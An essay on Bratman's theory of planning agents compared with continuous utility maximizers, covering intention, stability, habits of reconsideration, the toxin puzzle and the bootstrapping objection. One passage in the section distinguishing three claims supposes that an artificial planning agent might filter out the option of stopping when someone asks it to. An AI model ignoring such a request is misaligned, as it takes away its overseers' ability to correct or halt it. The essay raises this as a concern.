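# Planning Agents and Utility Maximizers: Intention, Commitment and Reconsideration

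## What is a planning agent, and how does it differ from a continuous maximizer?

A planning agent makes some decisions ahead of time and then reasons within the limits they set. If it has decided to take a weekend trip, it works out how to get there, rejects options that would conflict with going, and does not keep reconsidering whether to go. A continuous maximizer instead picks the option with the highest expected utility at each moment, and gives no weight to an earlier choice merely because it made it.

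The planning agent comes from the philosophy of action, where Michael Bratman described it in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). The continuous maximizer is an idealization from decision theory. Computer scientists soon took up Bratman's account as a design for artificial agents, and it is now a practical question whether artificial agents that govern themselves by plans are steadier, more predictable or easier to correct than those that maximize.

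### Beliefs, desires and expected utility

Bratman was arguing against a view that explains action with two kinds of mental state, desire and belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates Donald Davidson's view with the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Davidson called such a pair of desire and belief the agent's "primary reason" and held that the pair also causes the action. The causal claim matters because only the pair that caused the visit explains it. Larry may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it, yet not have gone there for the soda.

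Decision theory also uses beliefs and desires, but it represents them with numbers. Beliefs become probabilities, and desires become utilities, which measure how much the agent wants each outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

Suppose that on Monday Ruth is choosing between a weekend at the coast and a weekend at home in the city. A sunny weekend at the coast is worth 10 to her, and a wet one is worth 2. The city is worth 6 whatever the weather. The forecast gives a 30% chance of rain.

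- Coast: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6
- City: 6

So she should go, and she books a flight and a hotel. If the chance of rain is p, the coast is worth 10 − 8p, which is less than 6 when p is above one half. On Thursday the forecast worsens to a 60% chance of rain, so the coast is now worth 5.2.

If cancelling were free, a continuous maximizer in Ruth's place would recalculate on Thursday and stay at home. A maximizer takes account of its past, but only where the past affects the outcomes still ahead. If cancelling means losing a deposit worth 1, staying in the city is worth only 5, so the maximizer goes to the coast. The mere fact that it decided on Monday gives it no further reason to go. If cancelling and rebooking are both free and the forecast varies between 45% and 55%, the maximizer will change its plans every time the forecast crosses the break-even point.

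### Intention as a third kind of state

On the belief-desire picture, Ruth has gained a strong enough desire to go and some beliefs about how to do it between Monday morning and Monday evening. Bratman says that she has gained an intention, which means she is now settled on going, and that being settled is a distinct state that no combination of desires and beliefs amounts to.

One argument for this is that even strong desires do not settle what a person will do. A man can want clean teeth and believe that he needs a dentist to get them, yet stay at home until he intends to go. Another is that people can have conflicting desires without being at fault. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, imagines wanting to play basketball today and also wanting to finish a paper today, while knowing that there is time for only one. He would be at fault if he intended to do both.

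The argument from ties is harder to answer. Davidson came to accept that intentions are more than desires, and identified them with unconditional judgements that an action is desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention sets out Bratman's reply. Suppose someone has two equally good holidays to choose from and time for only one. If "desirable" means "better than the alternatives", she cannot intend either holiday, since neither is better. If it means only "no worse than the alternatives", she may intend both, although she knows she can take just one. Real people in this position pick a holiday and stop deliberating, and no ranking of the options captures that step.

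Some philosophers still argue that intentions reduce to desires and beliefs, but Yaffe (2022), in *What is an intention?*, says the dominant view is that intentions are distinctive in the norms that govern them. This dispute may not matter much for comparing kinds of agent. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, points out that a designer can give intentions a special role in a system whether or not they reduce to other states. That seems right, so the comparison can focus on the role intentions play.

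### What an intention does

Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, names four things that prior plans do: they settle practical questions, pose problems of means, filter the solutions to those problems, and guide action. Ruth's Sunday shows all of them. (Its details are Bratman's own, from *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), where he is the traveller.)

Ruth intends to fly home on Sunday evening, so she needs to decide how to get from the hotel to the airport. She could take a limousine in the afternoon, but she already plans to spend that time with an old friend, so she rules it out without comparing its price or comfort with the alternatives. She could still take a taxi or a bus after seeing her friend. To choose between them, she weighs speed and convenience against cost, as in the belief-desire picture, and settles on a taxi at six. When she sees that it is six,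 she goes out to look for one without reconsidering whether to go home.

A planning agent still weighs options, but only those its earlier intentions have left open. Cariani assumes, for the sake of definiteness, that it compares these by expected value, so it maximizes over a short list. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack outlined a computer program for a planning agent, with a filter for options incompatible with its plans and a quick test that lets some of them through anyway. They mention that plans are also useful because an agent that has decided to be somewhere can normally assume, in the rest of its reasoning, that it will be there.

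### The norms on plans

Intentions serve this purpose only if they meet certain standards, which Bratman treats as standards of rationality. A person who ignores these standards is reasoning badly, whatever she wants.

The first is consistency. Intentions are *weakly consistent* if the agent could combine them all into one plan without contradiction. They are *strongly consistent* if that plan could also succeed in a world where her beliefs are true. The intentions to have dinner in the city on Saturday and to spend that night at the coast might be weakly consistent, because a fast enough aeroplane would make both possible. But they are not strongly consistent given what Ruth believes about flights. Bratman requires strong consistency, other things equal.

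Bratman's video-game case shows how demanding this requirement is. A player works two machines at once, one with each hand, trying to steer a missile into a target on each. He knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. Hitting either brings a reward, so it is sensible to try for both. Yet if trying to hit a target meant intending to hit it, he would have two intentions that he knows cannot both succeed, and Bratman would have to call him irrational. Bratman concludes that the player intends only to *try* for each. Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies intention-like states. It is simpler to say that the player does intend both hits, and that the demand for consistency among plans is real but can sometimes be overridden.

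Means-end coherence requires an agent to fill in her plans in time. If Ruth intends to fly home and believes that she must book transport to do so, she has to intend to book it, though not right away. Bratman, Israel and Pollack let her postpone this reasoning until the plan is in danger of failing because a step is missing, and then she must do it. She could also meet the requirement by giving up the flight. But she cannot rationally keep intending to fly home while believing that she must book transport and deciding not to.

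Intentions are also stable: they resist reconsideration by default, though never absolutely. If Ruth learns that the airline has cancelled her flight, she cannot go on intending to take it. But if the forecast has only worsened, as on Thursday, Bratman holds that it can be reasonable for her not to reconsider, even though reconsidering would lead her to change her mind, since 5.2 is less than 6. Explaining when this is reasonable requires a separate theory.

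### Partial plans and policies

Ruth's plan on Monday is mostly gaps. Bratman, Israel and Pollack distinguish two ways in which a plan can be partial. A plan is *temporally partial* when it covers some periods and leaves others blank. Ruth has a flight on Friday and a friend to see on Sunday, but nothing planned for Saturday morning. A plan is *structurally partial* when it fixes an end and leaves the means for later, as hers did with the journey to the airport. Cariani adds that a plan can fix what the agent will do without fixing when, or in what order.

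The gaps are useful because agents do not know enough about the future for detailed plans to be worth making far ahead, and because a plan with fewer details conflicts with fewer other plans. In an example from the 1988 paper, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not necessarily with a plan just to buy the book, since the agent could pay by credit card.

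Some intentions are general. Suppose that Ruth always gets to the airport two hours before a flight. This is a *policy*, in Bratman's sense: an intention to act in a certain way whenever a certain kind of situation arises. Her intention to take the six o'clock taxi is over once she has taken it, whereas the policy comes back with every flight and is never finished. (In the mathematics of decision processes the same word means a rule that gives an action for every possible state. Ruth's policy is much smaller than that, and is silent about nearly everything she does.)

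The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum doubts that any of this requires a special state of intention. He thinks the requirements that connect a general intention to its instances, or a plan to its steps, are the same ones that apply to the phases of any action in progress. If he is right, these requirements still hold, but any norms specific to future-directed intention are redundant or spurious.

### Why plan at all?

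Bratman gives two reasons for deciding ahead rather than making each decision when it comes up. The first is that people are not, in his phrase, "frictionless deliberators". Thinking takes time, and the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely it is that the world will have changed in ways that invalidate its assumptions. Deciding ahead lets Ruth think on a quiet Monday and use the result on a rushed Sunday. It also helps on occasions when she would deliberate badly.

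The second reason is that Ruth has to coordinate with herself as well as with others. Her nights at the hotel have to match her flights, and booking the hotel would be pointless if she expected to change her mind by Thursday. Her friend keeps Sunday afternoon free because Ruth has said she is coming.

The first reason depends on the agent's limited resources. Bratman, Israel and Pollack grant that the maximizing model may be plausible for an idealized agent with unlimited resources, which could perhaps compute at each instant which available course of action has the highest expected utility. Cariani makes the same point about design. If deliberating took no more resources than filtering, an agent could always deliberate from scratch among all its options, and separate machinery for plans would save nothing. The need to coordinate depends less on these limits. Ruth's friend would still like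 to know whether to keep Sunday free, however fast Ruth can calculate. In later work Bratman added a third reason, that planning is part of how people govern their own lives. Millgram, reviewing *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), traces this addition to a worry about the first reason: if reconsidering would improve the choice on this occasion, the fact that it rarely does so seems a poor reason not to reconsider.

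### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Planning agents are not maximizers" can mean at least three things, and each of them needs its own argument.

It can mean that a planning agent does not calculate expected utility at each moment. This describes the agent's reasoning, and it is true of Bratman's agent almost by definition, since that agent is a planner because it leaves settled questions closed. It implies little about how the agent behaves. Had the forecast stayed at 30% all week, Ruth and the maximizer would have taken the same flight, even though she decided once and he recalculated every hour.

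It can also mean that no utility function represents the agent's choices. This is a claim about the pattern of the choices, so showing that the agent doesn't calculate utilities doesn't settle it. Whether it is true depends largely on what counts as an outcome. Suppose that on Thursday Ruth can cancel for free and the chance of rain is 60%. If she booked on Monday, she goes to the coast. If she has made no plan, she compares the two weekends and stays at home. Her beliefs and options are the same in both cases. So if outcomes consist only of a place and its weather, no single utility function fits both choices, because it would have to rank the coast strictly above the city and also strictly below it. Now count the bother of reopening the question as part of the outcome. Staying at home beats the coast by 0.8, so if the bother of rethinking and rebooking lowers her utility by more than that,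 going to the coast was the maximizing choice. Whether such a redescription is always available, and whether an agent that resists it can be exploited, are questions for decision theory.

Or it can mean that planning agents are safer for everyone else, which doesn't follow from either of the other two claims. Bratman called the ability to settle on plans a kind of "universal means", useful for pursuing very different goals, and harmful goals are among them. Stability lets the friend count on Ruth, but some philosophers, among them Hilary Bok and Sarah Paul, have asked whether intentions that resist reconsideration make people insensitive to moral reasons that arise after the decision. An artificial agent that discards options incompatible with its plan might similarly discard the option of stopping when someone asks it to. How safe a planning agent is depends on which ends it has adopted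 and on what can get it to reconsider them, and the definition of a planning agent specifies neither.

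## When is it rational to keep a plan without reopening it?

Ruth keeps her plan when the forecast worsens on Thursday, although she would drop it if she reconsidered. Hinchman (2017) asks how this can be rational. Ruth has to act on Friday, so it seems that her view on Friday should count, not her view on Monday.

Davidson thought there was little to explain here. He compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable given the agent's current beliefs. If those beliefs turn out to be wrong, she generally has no reason to act on the intention. Bratman replies that this view ignores the time and effort it takes to reconsider. It also ignores that people seldom decide whether to reconsider, and usually do or don't out of habit.

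### Habits of reconsideration

Some news, such as a cancelled flight, forces a person to reconsider a plan. Other news only strengthens the plan, as when Ruth hears that a second friend will be at the coast. The difficult cases involve news that counts against the plan without making it impossible. In Bratman's example, a man has chosen the theatre over a piano concert. At the door he finds that the tickets cost more than he expected, or on the way he hears about a string quartet he could go to instead. He can still do what he planned, but should he reconsider?

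It can be rational for an agent to keep a plan that he would change if he reconsidered it. Reconsidering takes time, and the plan is probably linked to his other plans by now, so he would have to find an alternative that fits with them and work out how to carry it out. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if the gain from changing the plan outweighs this time and effort. But he can't keep stopping to work out whether it does without getting, as Bratman puts it, "hopelessly tangled up". He has to rely on what he tends to notice and what tends to strike him as a problem.

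Bratman therefore assesses the agent's habit of reconsideration before the particular occasion. The habit is reasonable if its expected long-run effect on satisfying the agent's rational desires is good enough. If a reasonable habit leads Ruth not to reconsider on Thursday, it is reasonable of her not to. If she also formed the intention reasonably on Monday, it is reasonable for her to keep it, and so to act on it. Bratman calls this a *two-tier* consequentialism, in which consequences justify the habit and the habit justifies what she does on the day.

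The two tiers can conflict, as a made-up example shows. Suppose Ruth gets ten pieces of unwelcome news in a year. Thinking each one through lowers her utility by 1, and changing her plan would raise it by 4 on two occasions and by 0.5 on the other eight. If she always reconsiders, she gains 12 and loses 10, which leaves her 2 better off than if she never reconsidered. If she reconsiders only when the news is dramatic, and this catches one of the large gains and one of the small ones, she gains 4.5 and loses 2, which leaves her 2.5 better off. This habit is better than always reconsidering, though on one occasion it makes her miss a net gain of 3. On Bratman's account, it was reasonable of her not to reconsider even then.

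Benefits other than saving thought also count. A friend who knows that Ruth rarely drops a lunch appointment will be more willing to make one with her. Someone starting a book can more easily justify the early sacrifices if she knows that she won't treat every setback as an excuse to reopen the decision to write it.

Sometimes a person does stop to ask whether to reconsider. Livingston (1993), in *Le dilemme de Bratman*, retells Bratman's story of a politician in a televised debate who has planned to attack his opponent on a certain point. The opponent then makes that point unusually well. The politician wonders whether to drop the attack, sees that he has no time to work out another, and goes ahead with the one his team prepared. His decision not to reconsider is sensible. But if the attack was a foolish idea to begin with, that decision shouldn't make it a good one, so Bratman also requires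 that the agent formed the intention rationally.

### The charge of rule-worship

Rule utilitarians judge rules by their consequences and judge acts by whether they conform to the rules. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought this position unstable. Suppose a rule of keeping promises has good consequences overall, but breaking a promise made to a dying person on a desert island would have better consequences than keeping it. Someone who accepts the rule only because of its consequences seems to have no reason to keep this promise, and Smart called keeping it "superstitious rule-worship".

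Bratman recognizes that his own account invites the same objection. Suppose it is obvious to Ruth on Thursday that she would do better to change her plan, even allowing for the trouble of changing it, but following her generally excellent habits would mean going to the airport. If she values those habits only for their benefits, it is unclear why she should follow them now.

Bratman could reply that any good habit would include an exception for obvious cases. He thinks this is normally true but can't guarantee it, since whether a habit is better with the exception also depends on consequences. So he restricts the role of habits to cases that are not obvious. When it is obvious to an agent that reconsidering would be worth it, and she has no special reason to distrust her own judgement, she has to reconsider, just as she would if the airline had cancelled.

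This avoids rule-worship, but consequences alone don't explain why obviousness should have this special standing. Bratman argues that a reflective agent would otherwise have to believe both that results justify her habits and that she should ignore an overwhelming argument from results. The restriction also depends heavily on the clause about distrust, because a person who is tired, angry or slightly drunk finds many things obvious.

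Bratman conjectures that someone designing an artificial planner can do without the restriction. The designer can build in whichever strategies of reconsideration work best in the long run, with or without an exception for obvious cases. Because she reasons only about strategies, she never has to hold back a second judgement about the particular case. This seems right unless the machine can itself consider whether its strategies are justified, in which case it would be in Ruth's position.

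### Refusing to reconsider

So far the agent's beliefs have changed but her basic desires have not. In temptation, what she wants changes even though she learns nothing new. Holton argues in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* that people deal with temptation by forming a special kind of intention, a *resolution*, which serves partly to defeat contrary inclinations they expect to have. *The Normative Power of Resolutions* contrasts resolutions with an intention to make pizza rather than pasta for dinner, which it would be silly to call a resolution.

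Holton takes weakness of will to be giving up a resolution too readily, rather than acting against one's better judgement, as philosophers have traditionally held. A man who believes that he should stop eating meat but has never intended to stop is inconsistent, but not weak-willed. He would be weak-willed if he had repeatedly vowed to stop and kept ordering steak. Holding to a resolution is not always a strength, however. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one would be merely stubborn to continue.

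Holton thinks people resist temptation mainly by refusing to reconsider their resolutions. Fully reconsidering a resolution means suspending it, and someone who does that under strong temptation will probably revise it. Yet someone giving up cigarettes can't just put the matter out of his mind, because lighting up is automatic and he has to watch himself. Holton therefore describes a state in between, *rehearsal*, in which the smoker reminds himself of his resolution, and perhaps of his reasons for it, without suspending it.

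Holton finds support for this in the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments with young children. A child could ring a bell and get one cookie, or get two by waiting for an adult to come in. Children who could see either reward did far worse than those who couldn't. Those who managed to wait covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and occasionally told themselves that they were waiting for two cookies. Holton suggests that seeing the cookies weakened the children's resolve by making them reconsider. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that seeing a cookie makes a child want it more.

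In *Strength of Will*, a set of lecture notes, Holton (2009) says that a person is irrational if she reopens the question of whether to keep her plan, concludes that it would be rational to change her mind, and then doesn't change it. She is not irrational if she keeps the plan without ever reopening the question, even if she would have changed her mind had she done so.

In his example, a warship's instruments show that an attack is coming from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. The commander could wait, calculate the attacker's exact position and fire one missile. But she expects further attacks that will need her attention, so she forms the intention to fire a barrage across the whole arc at the best moment. She knows in advance that if she reconsidered at that moment, she would revise the plan. She is still rational, because she has better things to do than reconsider.

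Holton argues that, on this view, a stray thought is not enough to turn a rational abstainer into an irrational one, because reconsidering is an involved process. Someone told not to think of the number two will fail at once, but most people can easily obey an instruction not to do a long multiplication, since that takes many steps. Similarly, a smoker may be unable to avoid thinking of a cigarette but still able to avoid going through the case for having one.

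*Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises a harder problem for theories that treat a resolution as an intention backed by a second-order intention or desire. Temptation makes the reasons for giving in very vivid, and it is unclear why the reasons behind the second-order state should then seem any stronger than the reasons behind the original intention. Avoiding reconsideration may work well enough until the person has started to reconsider.

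### A second beer and a glass of toxin

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1999) compares two cases in which nothing unexpected happens, but when the time comes, the agent would rather not do what she planned.

Ann enjoys beer with dinner and a book afterwards, but after more than one beer she can't concentrate on the book. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book. Once she has drunk the first beer, she prefers a second. After dinner she goes back to her original preference. She knows all of this beforehand.

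The other case is the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers a man a large sum, payable on Tuesday, if on Monday he intends to drink a toxin on Wednesday. The toxin is disgusting but not lethal, and the man would gladly drink it for the money. But he only has to intend to drink it, and by Wednesday he will either have the money or not, whatever he does then.

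Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, sets out the two strategies Bratman rejects. Both include a *linking principle*, roughly that an agent should not settle on a plan if she expects that she ought to abandon it when the time comes. A *sophisticated* agent also holds that what is rational for her at any time depends on how she ranks her options then. She knows she will prefer a second beer at dinner, so she can't settle on the one-beer plan, and for the same reason she can't intend to drink the toxin. A *resolute* agent, of the kind Edward McClennen defends, carries out the plan it was best to adopt unless something unforeseen happens. She has one beer and reads her book, but she also drinks the toxin.

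Bratman thinks that a rational agent would stop at one beer and would not drink the toxin. To get both results, he adds a *no-regret condition*. Other things equal, an agent should stick with a plan she would now prefer to abandon if, at the end of the plan, she would be glad to have stuck with it and would regret having abandoned it.

| | When planning | When the time comes | Looking back |
|---|---|---|---|
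| Ann | prefers one beer and the book | prefers a second beer | glad if she stopped at one, sorry if she didn't |
| The toxin | prefers drinking it for the money to going without both | prefers not to drink | not glad if he drank, not sorry if he didn't |

Ann meets both parts of the condition and the man with the toxin meets neither, because the benefit comes from a different source in each case. Ann gets her evening with the book by doing what she intended. The man would get the money for intending to drink the toxin, so by Wednesday drinking it brings him nothing he wants then or will want later.

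The man also goes without the money. He knows on Monday that he ought not to drink on Wednesday, so by the linking principle he can't rationally settle on drinking. Alberts reads Bratman as recommending that the man form the intention on Monday and then not act on it. He objects that nobody can intend to do what he believes he won't do. The objection is reasonable, but it is hard to see how anyone who accepts the linking principle could make that recommendation.

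Holton is less sure that drinking would be irrational. People may be unable to form the intention to drink, but that wouldn't show that it was irrational to have it. He asks how we would bring up children in a world full of toxin cases, and notes that we already teach them not to reconsider what to do once they have promised. Someone brought up that way might drink the toxin without reconsidering. Bratman would consider that a mistake, because he thinks a reasonable agent would reconsider on Wednesday, when drinking is obviously pointless. They disagree about whether an agent must always reconsider when there is an obvious advantage in stopping.

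The no-regret condition has counterexamples too. Holton imagines Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and vows undying commitment to whichever of them he is with. Everyone involved can see that he should settle on one of them. But if he is contented by nature, he won't regret ending up with either, and if he is discontented, he won't be glad, so he fails the condition either way. Holton concludes that regret is a sign of a bad choice, not what makes it bad. Hinchman's *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) also offers a counterexample, and proposes keeping the look back from the end of the plan but making it a question of self-trust.

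### Does stability need a norm of its own?

Perhaps none of this calls for special habits. Any system whose reasoning takes time has to schedule its thinking, and a question that it has dealt with stays closed while it works on others. On this view stability is a by-product of scheduling, and every actual reasoner has some of it. Nor can every rule of reasoning be open to override by reflection, in people any more than in machines, which would remove the basis for Bratman's contrast between reflective agents and artificial ones. The scheduling view gives the simpler explanation of Ruth's Thursday, if she was merely busy. It does less well with Ann, who is sitting at the table with plenty of time to think. It also doesn't explain why Ruth's friend would want her to be more reliable than her shortage of time already makes her. (Treating the cost of thinking as part of what an agent maximizes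 is a formal theory in its own right.)

Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, starts from cases that Bratman set aside. Bratman wrote that in an earthquake he might abandon his intention to play bridge that evening without reconsidering it. Makowski thinks that disruptions like this, large and small, are common in travel, business and politics, and that planners there need *plasticity*, a readiness to modify a plan as its environment changes. A plastic planner deliberately leaves some means open and has substitutes in mind. For example, a traveller plans a holiday in Japan as part of a larger plan to see Asia. When a tsunami floods the area, he starts planning a visit to Singapore instead. By contrast, Mark, a businessman, has considered only a merger and has already spent money on it when the other company pulls out.

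These cases probably do involve reconsideration. The traveller seems to have thought again, and Bratman could class the tsunami as news that obliges him to. But Makowski does explain how a planner can prepare for having to change plans, which habits of reconsideration leave out. The traveller gives up Japan but keeps his plan to visit Asia, because he had left most of that larger plan open. A person could have excellent habits about when to reconsider and still, like Mark, have nothing to fall back on when she does.

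Intentions may not need norms of their own at all. If actions play the main role in practical rationality, as Tenenbaum holds in *Minimalism about Intention*, we don't need a separate norm against reconsidering. Someone who keeps reopening her decision to write a book goes wrong only if she fails to write it. She can reopen the decision every evening without fault, however unstable her intention, as long as she still writes every morning. This seems the better account of harmless dithering, which a norm on intentions might condemn for no good reason.

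The view that gives actions the main role has more trouble explaining why Ruth may keep her plan on Thursday without reconsidering it. A defender can say that her trip is already under way, since she has booked the flight and the hotel, and that a person partway through a long action needn't check at every step that it is still the best thing to do. This is plausible if she has booked the trip, but less so if she has only decided to go and hasn't yet done anything about it.

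## Does adopting an intention give an agent a reason to act on it?

Suppose Ruth has decided to go to the coast but hasn't booked anything or told anyone. If the decision itself were a reason to go, she could cite it to anyone who asked why she was keeping her plan. Many philosophers think it can't be a reason, because of an argument called the *bootstrapping objection*. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* traces the problem to a 1981 paper by Bratman.

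### The bootstrapping objection

Suppose the chance of rain was already 60% on Monday, but Ruth misread it as 30%. She mistakenly decided on the coast, which was worth 5.2, over the city, which was worth 6. If intending to go to the coast gives her a reason to go, and that reason counts for 1 on the same scale, the coast rises to 6.2 and she ought to go after all.

1. Suppose that intending to do something always gives an agent a reason to do it.
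2. People sometimes intend to do things that they have more reason not to do, because they are foolish, mistaken or wicked.
3. If the reasons against such an act are only slightly stronger than the reasons for it, the extra reason will tip the balance.
4. So an agent could sometimes make a foolish or wicked act the one she ought to do, merely by deciding to do it.
5. Nobody can do that.
6. So intending to do something does not always give an agent a reason to do it.

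The extra reason is a problem even if it is usually too weak to matter. Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, imagines a doctor who convinces him that a drug will cure him when in fact it will kill him. The danger of death far outweighs any reason that his decision to take the drug could provide. But suppose we make the drug milder until it causes only some irritation. At some point the reason provided by his decision would outweigh the harm, and his false belief that he ought to take the drug would become true because he had decided to take it. Even a weak reason seems too much when the plan is wicked. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, says that a would-be murderer can't give himself a reason to poison someone just by adopting the goal of killing that person.

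This conclusion leaves open whether good decisions give reasons. Piller (2013) argues in *The Bootstrapping Objection* that every version of Broome's objection fails. A defender of intentions could say that the problem in Ruth's case is her mistake. Once she discovers it, she has a strong reason to reconsider, which may outweigh the reason her intention gave her. Even so, Cullity's worry also applies to good decisions. The reasons for deciding to do something are the same as the reasons for doing it, and if the decision is a response to those reasons, it is hard to see how it could add to them.

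In another of Bratman's examples, a driver has two equally good roads to San Francisco, A and B, and decides on A. He has made no mistake, so it isn't absurd to say that he should now take A. Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons?*, still finds it implausible that someone with no reason for or against an act could make it what he ought to do by deciding on it. Yet the driver's decision does seem to change something, since he should now watch for the turning to A and can ignore the turning to B. A good account of intentions has to explain this without implying that Ruth has a reason to act on her mistake.

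### Changes that follow a decision

Decisions often have effects that give people reasons. Cullity imagines standing in a supermarket queue when he realizes that a better brand of toothpaste was five cents cheaper. He chose wrongly, but going back to the shelf may not be worth five cents. His decision explains why he is in the queue, but the bother of going back is his reason for staying there. Similarly, Raz points out that someone who has bought golf clubs would have to spend more money to take up tennis. That further expense counts against switching, but the money she has already spent does not, because it is gone whichever game she plays.

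Other people's reliance works the same way. If Ruth's friend has kept Sunday free, Ruth has a reason not to let her down. She would have that reason even if she had only pretended to have decided.

One of Raz's cases separates an intention from its effects. Suppose that films A and B are equally good, and someone intends to see A but buys a ticket for B. Raz says that she has a reason to change her intention, because the ticket has strengthened the case for seeing B.

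Group decisions are harder to explain this way. Cullity argues that a group that has decided something by a fair procedure has a reason to do it, even if it ought to have decided otherwise. But the fairness of the procedure explains that reason, and Ruth's private decision about her weekend involves no such procedure.

This leaves people who have decided but done nothing else, and whom nobody is relying on. Ruth is in this position before she books, and the driver is in it before he reaches the first turning.

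### Framework reasons

In his 1987 book, Bratman said that intentions provide *framework reasons*. These affect which options are relevant and admissible but add no weight to any option, so the coast is still worth 5.2 after Ruth forms her intention.

The difference matters if Ruth reconsiders. An agent that added 1 to the value of whatever it had planned would value the coast at 6.2 and go, however often it reconsidered, whereas Ruth would compare 5.2 with 6 and stay at home. Framework reasons therefore don't make her mistaken decision correct, though they may keep her from noticing the mistake.

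They also explain why the driver should watch for only one turning. Cullity gets a similar result when he imagines choosing between holidays in Melbourne and Tasmania, neither of which is better. He decides on Tasmania, and the next day someone offers him tourist maps. He now seems to have a reason to take a map of Tasmania but not one of Melbourne. Before he decided, he had enough reason to choose either place and a decisive reason not to choose both. His decision means that he no longer has enough reason to choose Melbourne, but it does not add a reason to go to Tasmania.

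This explains why he should get the map but not why he should stick with Tasmania, since he could switch to Melbourne without choosing both. Cullity also assumes that he will go to Tasmania unless he changes his mind, so the decision works partly as a prediction. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) argues that giving intentions a mainly predictive role brings back the worries about bootstrapping. A would-be murderer may be able to predict what he will do as well as a tourist can, but that shouldn't give him a reason to buy poison.

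### Requirements on combinations of attitudes

Broome denies that intentions are reasons but thinks that they affect what it is rational to do. He discusses the requirement to intend the means to one's ends in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, and it can be stated in two ways:

- *Narrow scope*: if an agent intends an end and believes that some means is necessary, rationality requires her to intend the means.
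- *Wide scope*: rationality requires that (if an agent intends an end and believes that some means is necessary, she intends the means).

Suppose the murderer believes he needs poison. On the narrow version, rationality requires him to intend to get some. On the wide version, which Broome accepts, it requires only that he not intend the murder and hold this belief without also intending to get poison, so he can comply by giving up his intention to murder.

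The driver can give up his plan just as easily. For Broome, an intention binds an agent only until he repudiates it, and he may repudiate it for no reason. That seems right when the driver is choosing between two roads to San Francisco. It is more troubling in Broome's case of Abraham, who has to choose between obeying God and saving his son Isaac when neither option is better. Abraham sets out to sacrifice Isaac and turns back at the mountain. Each choice may have been permissible when he made it, but he has destroyed his son's trust and would have done better never to set out. Broome's requirement doesn't identify anything wrong with this sequence, because Abraham can satisfy it at every step by changing his mind.

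Raz objects that even a wide-scope requirement leaves the murderer with a reason to take the means to his end. If he has a reason to comply with the requirement, he has a reason to do whatever would count as complying. Buying the poison would count, so he has some reason to buy it, and only because he intends the murder. Broome can reply that being rationally required to do something is different from having a reason to do it. This blocks the argument but doesn't explain why anyone should care about meeting the requirement.

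### Deriving the norms from norms on belief

Another approach is *cognitivism*, which explains some requirements on intentions by requirements on beliefs, as Brunero defines it in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*. Cognitivists usually try to explain the requirements of consistency between intentions and coherence between means and ends.

The explanation starts from the idea that people who intend to do something believe that they will do it. Millgram illustrates this, following Gilbert Harman, with a man who says his retirement is taken care of because he plans to win the lottery. The remark is funny because he has no good reason to believe that he will win. Similarly, if Ruth intends to fly home, she believes that she will. If she also knows that she can't fly without booking and that she won't book, her beliefs can't all be true.

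As with wide scope, she can restore consistency by dropping the plan, so a foolish intention gives her no reason to carry it out. But cognitivism doesn't cover every incoherent plan. Millgram reports Bratman's reply that people can be wrong about their own intentions. If Ruth wrongly thinks she intends to book, her beliefs may be consistent even though her plan lacks that step. Raz adds that the false belief seems too minor to be what is wrong with her. Someone who believes that an impossible action is possible might waste great effort on it, but a person who won't take the means to her end at least avoids that waste.

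The example of the two roads raises a further problem for cognitivism. Before the driver decides, he has no evidence that he will take A. If intending to take A includes believing that he will, he forms that belief without evidence, and it becomes true partly because he holds it. Cognitivism therefore seems to require a kind of bootstrapping in belief. It also does not explain why he should stay with A, since he can change his intention and his belief together.

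### Self-governance

From 2009, Bratman defended the norms on plans by arguing that they track what it takes for a planning agent to govern her own life. If Ruth intends to fly home but refuses to book, she has no clear stand on going home, so she isn't governing herself on that question. If she has reason to govern herself, she has reason to be coherent, even if coherence brings her nothing else on this occasion.

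He extends the argument to self-governance over time, where it supports what he calls a "modest plan conservatism". This could give the driver a slight reason to stay with A when nothing favours B. But the driver seems unlikely to lose control of his life by switching roads on a whim. The argument is more convincing for someone who has chosen between two equally good careers and would otherwise move back and forth between them.

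If self-governance is valuable and carrying out a plan is part of governing oneself, someone with a wicked plan may have some reason to carry it out. Bratman raised this worry himself, using the example of Iago, the villain of *Othello*. He can say that Iago would also be coherent if he abandoned his plot, and that the reasons against carrying it out are overwhelming. But he can't easily say that Iago has no reason at all to carry it out, which seems to be the right verdict on Raz's murderer.

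Millgram doubts that people care about self-governance as much as Bratman needs them to. They long to be swept away by passion, take jobs that put them at an employer's mercy, and use their phones to rearrange plans by the minute. He also describes a battalion commander acting on orders who fails to plan coherently. The commander isn't running his own life, yet he seems to make the same mistake as a self-governing person who plans incoherently. If so, self-governance can't fully explain why incoherence is a mistake. Millgram suggests a different reading, on which there is no answer to where an agent stands unless the agent is coherent. That would explain the commander's mistake if his orders leave him a stand of his own to take. But it makes coherence part of being a certain kind of agent, and it is less clear that this gives him a reason to be that kind of agent.

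### Reasons created by the will

In *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, Brunero attributes to Scanlon and Chang the more limited claim that intentions can affect an agent's reasons when she has sufficient reason for each of several options but conclusive reason for none. In Chang's version, the will can create reasons when the reasons given by the options themselves don't settle the choice.

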